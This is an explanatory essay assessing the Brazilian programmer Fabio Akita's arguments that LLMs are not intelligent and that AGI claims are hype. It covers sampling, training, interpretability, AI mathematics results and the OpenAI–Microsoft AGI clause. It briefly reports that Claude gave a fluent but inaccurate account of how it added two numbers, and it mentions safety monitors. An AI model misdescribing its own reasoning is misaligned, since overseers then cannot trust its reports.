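# Fabio Akita on why large language models are not intelligent and AGI claims are hype

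## Who is Fabio Akita, and what does Akita say a language model is?

Fabio Akita is a Brazilian programmer who has explained software to other programmers for twenty years, mostly in Portuguese, through a blog, a YouTube channel and hours-long podcast interviews. Since 2023, Akita has focused increasingly on large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM learns from text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Akita holds that LLMs are text generators without intelligence, that their present architecture cannot lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that companies announce AGI because doing so is profitable. Akita also uses these models every day and likes them, which has puzzled much of the audience.

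### A public career in software

The career facts come from Akita's own account. In *20 Years of Blogging*, Akita (2026) describes starting in multimedia agencies, consulting on SAP (business software for large companies), and leaving in 2006 to work with Ruby on Rails, an open-source framework for building websites. Akita started the blog, AkitaOnRails, on 5 April of that year. Akita ran a conference, Rubyconf Brasil, from 2007 to 2018, then shut it down and started the YouTube channel Akitando, which by Akita's count grew past 500,000 subscribers. For several years the blog contained little besides transcripts of the videos.

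Akita's blog, AkitaOnRails, revived when Akita began working on AI full time at the beginning of 2025. Its "llms" tag covers 79 posts, dated from April 2025 to October 2026. In October 2026 Akita also published a free book, *Competent Enough*, compiled from the year's posts. In April 2026 Akita used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to translate 354 of the blog's 727 Portuguese posts into English, so the English wording of many older posts is an LLM's translation.

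Akita has publicly explained LLMs since at least 19 June 2023, the date AkitaOnRails gives for Akitando episode 142, "Entendendo COMO ChatGPT Funciona" ("Understanding HOW ChatGPT Works"). Akita brought the argument to a larger audience on 13 June 2025 on Flow Podcast, a Brazilian interview show. Five days later, Akita (2025) put the case in writing in *AGI or Skynet Isn't Coming Anytime Soon*, adding that once someone has worked out how neural networks operate, any computer science undergraduate can learn it, and nobody needs to defer to a few famous names.

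Many who saw clips of the interview concluded that Akita was against AI. Akita (2026) answers them with some irritation in *RANT*, a post of 24 February. Akita says the interview opened with the hysteria around *AI 2027* (a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's talk of AGI being close, and stories of AIs plotting to kill their owners. Akita then spent hours explaining how a model computes its next token.

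### How a model picks the next token

That computation is a loop. Software splits the user's text into tokens and uses the model's weights, billions of numbers learned in training, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities, draws one of the more likely tokens, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The answer is all the text added before the loop stops. Nobody disputes this part. Evan Morikawa, who led OpenAI's applied engineering team when ChatGPT launched, describes the same repeated prediction in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?*.

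The scores come from a transformer, the neural network design published in 2017 that today's leading LLMs use. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training adjusts these numbers until words with related uses have vectors that differ in regular ways. Akita (2025), in *LLM Hello World*, gives the standard example, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives "queen". A step called attention then compares each token with the ones before it and mixes in information from the most relevant ones, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". Akita warns that the explanation is "ABSURDLY rough", and this is true of the part on attention, which the post confuses with sliding-window attention, a variant that saves computation by comparing each token with only a fixed number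 of preceding tokens, whether or not they are relevant.

A small case shows the arithmetic of the draw. Suppose the text so far reads "The capital of Brazil is" and only three tokens are in the running: "Brasília" with a score of 2.0, "São" (the start of São Paulo) with 1.0, and "Rio" with 0.1. The usual conversion, softmax, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

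probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here s is a score and T is the temperature, a setting the user can often change. At T = 1, the three exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1.105, and the first is about 66% of their sum, 11.212. At T = 0.5, each score doubles before the exponential is taken, which widens the gaps.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
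|---|---|---|---|
| Brasília | 2.0 | 66% | 86% |
| São | 1.0 | 24% | 12% |
| Rio | 0.1 | 10% | 2% |

As T approaches zero, the draw becomes a choice of the most likely token, which programmers call greedy decoding. Other settings shorten the list before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At T = 1, for example, a top-p of 0.9 would drop "Rio" and keep the other two.

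In *Dissecting an Ollama Modelfile*, Akita (2025) tried these settings on Qwen3, an open Chinese model. At a temperature of 0.6, variables changed their names for no reason and a Chinese character appeared in the middle of the code. Akita settled on 0.1 or 0.2 for programming, and concluded that randomness is built into LLMs in general and that hallucinations (confident false statements) are basically more of that randomness.

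The second half of that lesson is wrong, or at least badly incomplete. If the scores of "Brasília" and "Rio" in the example were swapped, greedy decoding would give the false answer every time, without any randomness. The random draw adds variety and some errors, but whether the most likely answer is true depends on the scores, which come from training.

### What training puts into the weights

In pretraining, the first stage of training, software goes through an enormous quantity of existing text and has the model compute probabilities for each next token. It then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare explains that GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were all trained this way, and that GPT-3 differed in scale, with more layers, parameters and data.

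After pretraining alone, a model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning, as mesuvash defines it in an online demonstration, addresses this by training the model further on prompts paired with suitable answers. In June 2025, Akita described this stage as feeding the network millions of ready-made questions and answers, and concluded that an LLM answers exactly as the company behind it told it to, and nothing more. That conclusion goes too far, because the pairs teach a way of answering that the model then applies to questions for which no employee wrote an answer.

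In the autumn of 2026, Akita carried out both stages at home on a single graphics card. According to the summary on AkitaOnRails, his model had 337 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens of text. Training took 137 hours, and the electricity cost at most about 80 reais. The model wrote 58 of 100 simple Python functions correctly but failed every task that involved working inside a code repository.

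Reasoning models go through a further stage of training, and "predicting the next word" no longer describes its aim well. The model generates several attempts at a problem, including the intermediate steps, and a program checks each result, for instance by comparing it with the known answer to a sum or by running the code. Training then adjusts the weights to make sequences like the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to supply the steps. The model still generates one token at a time, but the steps are tokens too, and each becomes part of the text from which the model computes what follows. The model can therefore use far more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one by generating more steps.

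A hobbyist tested *nanochat-d24* (2026), a model with 1.38 billion parameters, after each stage of training. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, the model solved none after pretraining, 10.2% after instruction tuning and 16.5% after reward-based training on that kind of problem. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its score rose from 23.6%, roughly what guessing among four options yields, to 35.3% and then 35.6%. So the reward-based stage improved arithmetic, its target, but barely changed general knowledge. This is weak evidence about the leading models, because it comes from one small model and their reward-based stage is much larger.

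This has limited consequences for Akita's description. A reasoning model still generates text one token at a time, but its probabilities reflect both what a person would be likely to write next and what led to a correct result. Akita's February 2026 summary, in which the model tries to figure out the most likely next word, leaves out the second influence.

### From a model to a coding agent

A language model only produces text and cannot open a file by itself. In April 2025 Akita wrote a teaching program, Tiny Qwen CLI, to show how little is needed to let a model read files. Its opening instructions tell the model to write a command, LOAD_FILE and a file name in square brackets, whenever the user asks about a file. The program scans the output for such commands, runs a short script that reads the file, adds the contents to the conversation, and sends a message asking the model to continue.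 The model then generates its next tokens from text that includes the file. Akita calls a small program of this sort an "LLM agent".

The loop becomes a coding agent when it has commands for editing files and running tests, and continues until the tests pass. Programmers call the software around the model its harness. A writer at Latent Space argues that agents started to work because models and harnesses improved together, while Akita, by October 2026, gave most of the credit to the harness.

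Akita stresses that a model's files are read-only, so nothing a user types changes the weights. In Tiny Qwen CLI, the conversation disappears when the program closes. Companies that run commercial services can keep conversations and train a later model on some of them, though Akita thinks most chats are garbage for that purpose.

### "Glorified text generator"

Akita calls an LLM a "glorified text generator". The word "glorified" is aimed at people who know little about AI, who, Akita writes, look at it the way the apes in *2001: A Space Odyssey* look at the monolith. Akita also still calls every current model a "stochastic parrot". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced that phrase in a 2021 paper to describe a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Akita defines it more narrowly, as something that repeats material by a partly random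 method. The draw in the worked example is partly random, but the loop doesn't show whether the model merely repeats material or whether meaning plays any part in the scores.

Akita says many people see a mind in a language model because humans are easily fooled into treating things as persons. His evidence is Eliza, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum created in 1966. Eliza had no neural network and worked by matching phrases and turning them back on the user. Akita adds that it passed the Turing test, which overstates the history. As emptysqua.re's *What is an LLM?* describes the test, a person exchanges written notes with an unseen human and an unseen computer, and the computer passes if the person cannot guess which is which. Some of Weizenbaum's users did confide in Eliza as though it understood them, which falls well short of passing but is enough to support Akita's point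 that fluent replies are poor evidence of a mind.

None of this makes LLMs useless, and Akita is plainly tired of having to say so. Akita compares them to the autocorrect on a phone, which everyone finds useful even though it sometimes makes mistakes and nobody credits it with intelligence or personality. The comparison is a good answer to people who took "text generator" as an insult. It shows that a tool can be useful without intelligence, but not that LLMs lack intelligence.

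The same post repeats a motto that Akita had already made well known, "Your hype about AI is inversely proportional to your knowledge of AI". Akita aims it at startup founders who put code into production that they cannot review, and at employers who dismissed their programmers because they believed AI would write better code. The motto does not hold for everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much to popularise the method by which neural networks learn, expects AI to have far larger effects than Akita does, both good and bad.

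Akita defines AGI as an intelligence that reasons and decides for itself, as a human does, and can evolve autonomously. Companies use other definitions, some of them economic, so Akita and a chief executive can agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether AGI has arrived. The requirement to evolve autonomously is hard to meet for a model whose weights stay fixed after training.

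Akita tends to argue all at once that LLMs do not reason or understand, that their architecture cannot reach AGI without a breakthrough nobody has made yet, and that AGI announcements are marketing. These claims need different evidence. Whether LLMs reason depends on how they handle unfamiliar problems and on what happens inside them before they produce each token. The claim about architecture is a forecast, even though Akita calls the conclusion "objective and mathematical". The marketing claim is about companies' motives, and a company that exaggerates to make money may still turn out to be right.

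## Do Akita's arguments show that LLMs cannot reason or reach AGI?

In the post of 18 June 2025, Akita calls it a certainty that the current LLM architecture cannot lead to AGI. Akita argues that programmers know exactly how these models work, that DeepMind has proved the limit mathematically, and that an LLM can only recombine what it saw in training. Akita also says that nobody should have to prove a negative, and that the burden of proof lies with whoever is selling the claim. That is a fair answer to a chief executive who promises AGI, but "certainty" and "mathematically proven" are also strong claims, and Akita has the burden of supporting them.

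### What programmers know about an LLM

Akita says any good programmer can load a model into PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, explore every dimension, and work backwards from an answer to see why the model produced it. He thinks outsiders mistakenly imagine a mysterious layer inside the model that not even programmers understand.

The first part is right. Anyone with an open model can read every weight and record every number the model computes to produce a token. Explaining those numbers is much harder. Akita could print every weight of the small model trained at home, but the printout would not show why the model gets some simple functions right and others wrong. Programmers write the procedure that adjusts the weights, not the weights themselves, so finding out what the weights compute takes experiments, which are the work of a research field called interpretability.

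Three months before Akita's post, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) published a set of such experiments in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity corresponding to Texas before the model produced "Austin", although the word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped in the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had combined two facts, and changing the middle step changed its conclusion. They also reported that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

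The gap has not closed since. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that Anthropic's team would turn to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. That difficulty is evidence against the claim that any good programmer could trace an answer back to its causes. Translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, though the team does not think them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

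Akita is right, at least, that our inability to explain a model's computation is not evidence that the model has a will. He compares people who infer a hidden mind from this gap in our knowledge to someone who watches *The Ring*, in which a spirit climbs out of a television, and then says "you can't prove it's not possible".

But the way an LLM produces its output doesn't show that it cannot reason, either. To continue a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model must either have memorised the sentence or get from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Both routes produce the same token. If reasoning means combining information through intermediate steps to reach a conclusion that wasn't already stored, the experiment found a small instance of it. Someone who defines reasoning as requiring consciousness can still deny that the model reasons, but their argument then no longer depends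 on how the model generates tokens.

Another of the Anthropic experiments supports Akita's argument better. Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it gave a fluent but inaccurate explanation, describing the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A reasoning model's written steps are therefore weaker evidence of how it reached an answer than they appear to be.

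Akita's claim that companies supply an LLM's answers ready-made was already out of date in June 2025, because of reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had described one in *DeepSeek-R1* that January. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, the researchers did not train the model on ready-made answers. They gave problems to a model that had only been pretrained and rewarded it for correct final results in the required format. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek chose the problems and the reward, but its employees did not tell the model how to solve the problems.

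### The DeepMind theorem

Akita writes that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, "has already proven it mathematically", but he names no paper. His explanation, that solving any problem would take "a causal model of all problems", suggests he means *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of DeepMind.

A causal model represents what would change if someone intervened, not just what tends to occur together. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. An agent that has learned only the correlation will predict storms well until someone tampers with the barometer.

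Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment with a definite causal structure. They then change the environment, for instance by fixing one of its variables, and measure how much the agent loses by deciding imperfectly:

regret = expected utility of the best decision − expected utility of the agent's decision

Their theorem shows that any agent whose regret stays below some small bound across a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. As the bound shrinks to zero, the model converges on the true one. The proof extracts the model by mixing two interventions in varying proportions and noting the proportion at which the agent's decision flips. Each flip determines a relation between the underlying probabilities, and enough flips recover the model. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not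 alter the other variables that affect the outcome, and that the best decision differs from one environment to another.

The sequel, *General agents contain world models*, by Richens and colleagues, appeared in June 2025, the same month as Akita's post. It drops the first of those assumptions and covers agents that pursue goals over many steps. A toy case shows the idea of the proof. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp 30% of the time, and that an agent can choose between two goals for its next 100 presses, having the lamp light at most k times or having it light more than k times. When k is small, a competent agent chooses "more than k". It switches near k = 30, and the switching point reveals its estimate of the probability. The better the agent performs and the longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate the model one can extract from its choices.

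Both results show that if an agent is this capable, it has learned a model. Neither is specifically about transformers or text, and neither shows which systems can become that capable. The first theorem implies that an LLM either does not adapt well across many changes or has learned an approximate causal model. To reach Akita's conclusion from there, one must also assume that training on text cannot produce such a model.

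That premise has some merit. Passive observation often cannot settle which of two correlated things causes the other, and a system that had only ever watched barometers and storms would struggle to tell whether one caused the other. But text contains many reports by people who did intervene, along with their explanations of what caused what. A coding agent also intervenes when it changes a line, runs the tests and sees what breaks. We don't yet know how good a causal model today's LLMs get from all this, and finding out will take experiments.

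Akita also says that an LLM would need to know the answer to every question beforehand, which makes the problem "undecidable and non-computable". But a model does not need a stored list of answers. Someone who knows Newton's laws can work out the path of a stone that nobody has ever thrown. A problem is undecidable if no single program gives the right yes-or-no answer for every one of its infinitely many cases. The standard example is whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. The DeepMind theorems do not prove undecidability in this sense. Akita's example, "what's the new discovery that will enable AGI?", is a single question, and undecidability does not apply to single questions.

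The argument would also apply to more than LLMs. If solving every possible problem is beyond computation, no computer program can do it, including one built on the unknown discovery that Akita says might bring AGI in two years or in twenty.

### Recombination, and a converter that stalled

Evidence can test the third argument most directly. Akita wrote in June 2025 that an LLM can complete a text only with information from its training and with random combinations that sometimes look new but aren't. If "combinations" is read loosely, the claim excludes nothing, because all proofs, including those written by people, combine known symbols by known rules. The strict reading is that no LLM can reach a true result that was missing from its training data, which a single clear counterexample would refute.

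By September 2026 Akita was making a milder and much better argument, about the cost of using LLMs and the conditions under which they work well. In the subtitle of his post *The Limits of LLMs*, he calls them good at reproducing what exists and expensive for what doesn't. In the summary on the blog, he points out that models learn from public material, while 81.5% of activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, happens in private repositories. He says an LLM "spins in directed brute force" when it has no reference to study and no oracle (a way to check automatically whether a result is right).

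Its best illustration is a hobby project that Akita (2026) describes in *AI Challenge*. Akita wanted a program to convert games for Nintendo's NES, a 1980s console, to run on its rival, Sega's Master System. The consoles have different processors and very different video chips. Akita began in late May with Claude, GPT and other models. They converted all of *Super Mario Bros.*, but it ran so slowly that it needed an emulator set to 500% overclock, five times the console's normal speed. Akita worked through June and July, got stuck, and paused the project in August.

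Meanwhile, a developer called lackoftrack27 published a Master System version of the same game, rewritten by hand, that runs at full speed. In early September Akita gave that code to two newer models, Claude Fable and GPT Astra, to study what it did differently. Akita also had an oracle, which runs the original and converted games side by side with the same button presses and compares their memory on every frame. The Master System has 59,736 processor cycles to draw each frame. The converted game had been using about 370,000, and the changes cut that to 118,296, still nearly twice the number available. *Castlevania*, a bigger game, boots and responds to the controller but runs two to three times too slowly even with the 500% overclock.

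lackoftrack27's largest saving is the one that Akita's converter could not adopt. The port rearranges the game's objects in memory, which cuts the cost of a common operation from about 70 units of time to 14. This is safe only because a certain value in the program always lies between 0 and 6. The programmer knew that, and an automatic translator has no safe way to discover it. Akita concludes that the deepest optimisations are those "a machine can't infer on its own".

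That conclusion confuses the translator with the LLM. The translator is an ordinary program that must work on any game, and deciding for every possible program whether a value stays within a range is undecidable. lackoftrack27 avoided the problem by reading one game's code. An LLM could read the same code and notice the same fact, though the models in Akita's project evidently hadn't done so before a human showed how. The episode is also a single case, and several things changed between the stall and the recovery. Akita gained a reference and newer models, and he relied on the oracle throughout the recovery, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The episode is still good evidence that models in mid-2026 could work on an unfamiliar problem for two months and miss what one skilled hobbyist found.

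### Navier–Stokes and "brute force"

Mathematics is where the strict version of the claim fails. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force, such as stirring. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite velocity at some point in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows a blow-up in the case with an outside force.

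In an early version of a post on the week's AI news, Akita (2026) wrote that OpenAI "did not solve the canonical problem", because mathematicians regard the version without a force as the deep one. But the official problem statement, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that, with no force, smooth solutions always exist. Statements C and D say that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, no smooth solution exists. The force must be well behaved, so the infinity cannot simply be put in through it. A forced blow-up therefore counts, as Akita concedes in the later version of the post. Akita (2026), in *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads from OpenAI, Anthropic*, adds that the unforced question remains open, and that the Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" settled on 11 September while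 taking its time over verification and credit.

Akita's main reply is that OpenAI won by brute force, through a giant automated search in which computing power did what mathematical genius had not. By Akita's figures, around 10,000 agents ran in parallel for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. Akita cites a *New Scientist* estimate of about $15 million at list prices, and confirmation from Noam Brown of OpenAI that the result "cost millions".

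The expense is real, but literal brute force can have played only a small part. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a typical order of size, allows 10¹⁵ strings of just three tokens. The whole run produced about 1.3 × 10¹¹ tokens, far too few to write each of those strings once, and the proof was about a hundred pages long. Nearly all the narrowing of the search came from the models' ability to pick steps worth trying. That ability is what is in dispute, and Akita concedes most of the point when he calls the search "directed" in the later post.

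A better objection is that the idea may have come from humans. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem for months as a personal project. Buckmaster says, in an account Akita takes from TechCrunch and *Fortune*, that OpenAI's proof followed an approach almost nobody else was pursuing and appeared days after he had mentioned the project to a mathematician at OpenAI. He asked whether the model had trained on their sessions. OpenAI denies the substance of the account and says it never saw their work. If Buckmaster is right, humans supplied the approach and the models completed the proof, which would fit Akita's view that heavy computing can close "the final leg" of certain problems.

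Akita also has support from Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, who worries that AI produces answers without the understanding that human effort brings. Tao and 24 other medallists made a related argument in a public letter. Their complaint is about the purpose of mathematics, and it doesn't imply that AI's proofs only rearrange old material.

### After the Riemann hypothesis

Two months later, on 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a bigger result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it in *Lean verification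 of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

No training data contained that proof, because nobody had one. A human guided the work, so it doesn't show an AI setting its own course, which Akita's definition of AGI requires. But Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A machine that could only retrieve information or shuffle it at random could not have done that.

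It was also part of a broader pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. If AI were mainly searching through candidates by brute force, one would expect it to do best at finding counterexamples, since a single one disproves a conjecture. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

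Akita's milder claim holds up better against this than the strict one, because mathematics has an excellent oracle. Lean rejects a bad proof without anyone having to read it, so a model can fail thousands of times without taking up much of anyone's time. The sociologist Harry Collins makes a similar distinction in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He grants that a computer working in a closed space, with clean data or fixed rules, can discover things that humans have not found and perhaps cannot. But he argues that frontier science also requires settling what counts as data and inventing words for problems that nobody foresaw, which takes membership of a community of scientists.

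The leading models still fall short on work without an oracle. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a serious handicap when no outside check exists. Akita could fairly cite all of this, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. A 17-point gap between two models of the same general design suggests that training and tuning account for a good part of the shortfall.

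## Why does Akita call AGI announcements and extinction warnings marketing?

Akita thinks the people who announce AGI, and many of those who warn that it will kill us, benefit when others believe them. He has made the case at length twice. In June 2025 he traced talk of AGI to a contract between OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft. In September 2026 he put more weight on chip sales and stock market listings.

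### The contract that gave AGI a legal meaning

In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" and predicted that AI agents could start joining workplaces that year, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Now Knows How To Build AGI, Says Altman*. Akita noticed that Satya Nadella of Microsoft sounded more sober in February, as did Sundar Pichai of Google in June. He attributed the change to a clause under which OpenAI would stop sharing technology with Microsoft once OpenAI reached AGI. He concluded that every argument over whether something is AGI is more about bargaining between companies and investors than about technology.

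The clause was real. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces it to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is too vague for a contract because it doesn't say how to count kinds of work or who measures them. A 2023 agreement reportedly added that, for the contract's purposes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profit its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

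Akita calls the contract's AGI threshold a revenue target with "nothing cognitive in there". The reported threshold was the ability to generate a set amount of profit, not revenue. The Decoder explains that this was added to a requirement to outperform humans at most valuable work, so the contract also included a test of the technology itself. The profit threshold makes sense as protection for investors, whose returns OpenAI had capped. It stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI and walking away before its systems could generate enough to pay them in full. Akita is right that such a threshold has little to do with what intelligence is.

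It is less clear how much power the clause gave OpenAI, because the companies never published the full contract. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. But The Decoder notes that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, which would have put the $100 billion threshold many years away. OODA Loop, a news site, summarises a report that OpenAI executives including Altman thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella was sceptical and Microsoft wanted the clause removed. Each company's view matched its interest, which is the best evidence for Akita's account.

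The contract doesn't explain all the statements Akita uses it to explain. Pichai runs Google, which was not a party to it. And about two weeks after his confident post, Altman told fans to lower their expectations in response to rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*. If Altman had cared only about leverage over Microsoft, he could have let the rumours spread.

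The companies then dismantled the clause in two steps. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would now include models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. A joint statement in February 2026 left the definition and the procedure unchanged.

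On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. GeekWire, citing The Information, puts the cap at $38 billion. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI condition is gone. OpenAI still brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. None of that revenue now seems to depend on how AGI is defined.

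Akita's September 2026 post cites the $100 billion definition in the present tense, although the companies had dropped the condition more than four months earlier. The contract therefore cannot explain the AGI declarations made that month.

### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He presented this as his personal belief and left users to decide for themselves. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler adds that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Akita picks out another of Brockman's remarks, "everyone has a different definition of AGI", and says that it refutes the whole claim. The remark at least makes the claim very hard to check.

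Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and that 400,000 more processors were coming online. Akita compares him to a man who sells shovels to prospectors and announces that the gold is infinite. The comparison is fair. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The post was Huang's second such declaration of the year. TechSpot points out that he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

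Whether a model counts as AGI depends on the definition. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Nvidia has defined AGI as a system that earns top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests in many fields. Akita recalls that Huang also once defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. A model that earned top scores on every exam but did most paid work worse than people do would be AGI under Nvidia's definition but not under OpenAI's charter. It would also fail Akita's own test if it could not evolve by itself.

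Nvidia and OpenAI were sending different messages, although Akita treats them as the same. OpenAI's official account did not use the term AGI at the launch. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The people behind ARC-AGI 3, one of the benchmarks OpenAI had cited, also said they were not claiming AGI. Astra scored 99.9% on it with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with the standard one.

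Huang's statement that AGI has arrived is nearly worthless as evidence, because his financial interest gives him good reason to say so whether or not it's true. That interest doesn't make the claim false, as The Next Web also says, but only tests of the model can provide strong evidence either way.

### Hinton, LeCun and the burden of proof

Akita is just as wary of famous scientists. Many people believe Geoffrey Hinton's warnings because the press calls him the godfather of AI. Akita replies that Hinton popularised the learning method backpropagation but did not invent it, and that students such as Ilya Sutskever did much of the work credited to Hinton. More importantly, he says, past achievements don't make someone's speculation about the future more reliable. Anyone who trusts authority should also believe Yann LeCun, who thinks LLMs will get nowhere near AGI, and the physicist Roger Penrose,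 a Nobel laureate who argues that consciousness is not computable. Trusting authority therefore means accepting views that contradict one another.

That answers the argument for deferring to Hinton, but it doesn't support Akita's own forecast. If Penrose is right that human intelligence needs something no computer can compute, then LeCun's attempts to build it in software will fail along with the LLMs. So will the new discovery that Akita thinks AGI needs, unless it involves a machine that does more than compute. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, sides with Hinton.

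In June 2025, LeCun was at Meta, working on V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video. He left at the end of that year and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs to develop "world models" of this kind, on the premise that LLMs alone will not reach human-level intelligence. He now has a rival product to sell, so Akita's question about who profits applies to him as well. That doesn't make his technical arguments any better or worse, and the arguments of people who disagree with him should also be judged on their merits.

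Akita doesn't always follow his own advice about authority. In 2025 he wrote that he and LeCun had separately reached the same conclusion from first principles, just as both would get 4 from 2 + 2. But Hinton knows the same principles and reached a different conclusion, so the question isn't as clear-cut as arithmetic. In September 2026 Akita wrote that people who genuinely understand the subject "are not desperate", but Hinton and Bengio presumably understand it too. He quoted LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had compared the fear of extinction to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars", a line that goes back to 2015.

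Akita argues that whoever sells a claim has the burden of proving it. That rule supports only the modest position that nobody has shown LLMs will lead to AGI. Akita is certain that they cannot, which is a claim about every model anyone will ever build on the present architecture. The DeepMind theorems don't prove this, so his claim, like Hinton's, is a forecast, though it may be a good one.

Akita doesn't draw this conclusion, but if the burden of proof lies with the seller, AI companies should have to show that their systems are safe, just as a manufacturer has to show that a new aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. A worried engineer doesn't have to prove that the aircraft will crash. People who put a number on the risk of extinction should give evidence too. Akita mentions an alignment researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance at more than 10% within a decade, but that figure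 is a personal judgement that nobody knows how to check.

### Does fear sell?

Akita argues that because AGI has no agreed meaning, people picture the machine they know from films, which wakes up and exterminates humanity. A technology that seems more dangerous also seems more powerful, he says, so investors will pay more for the company that built it. He pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

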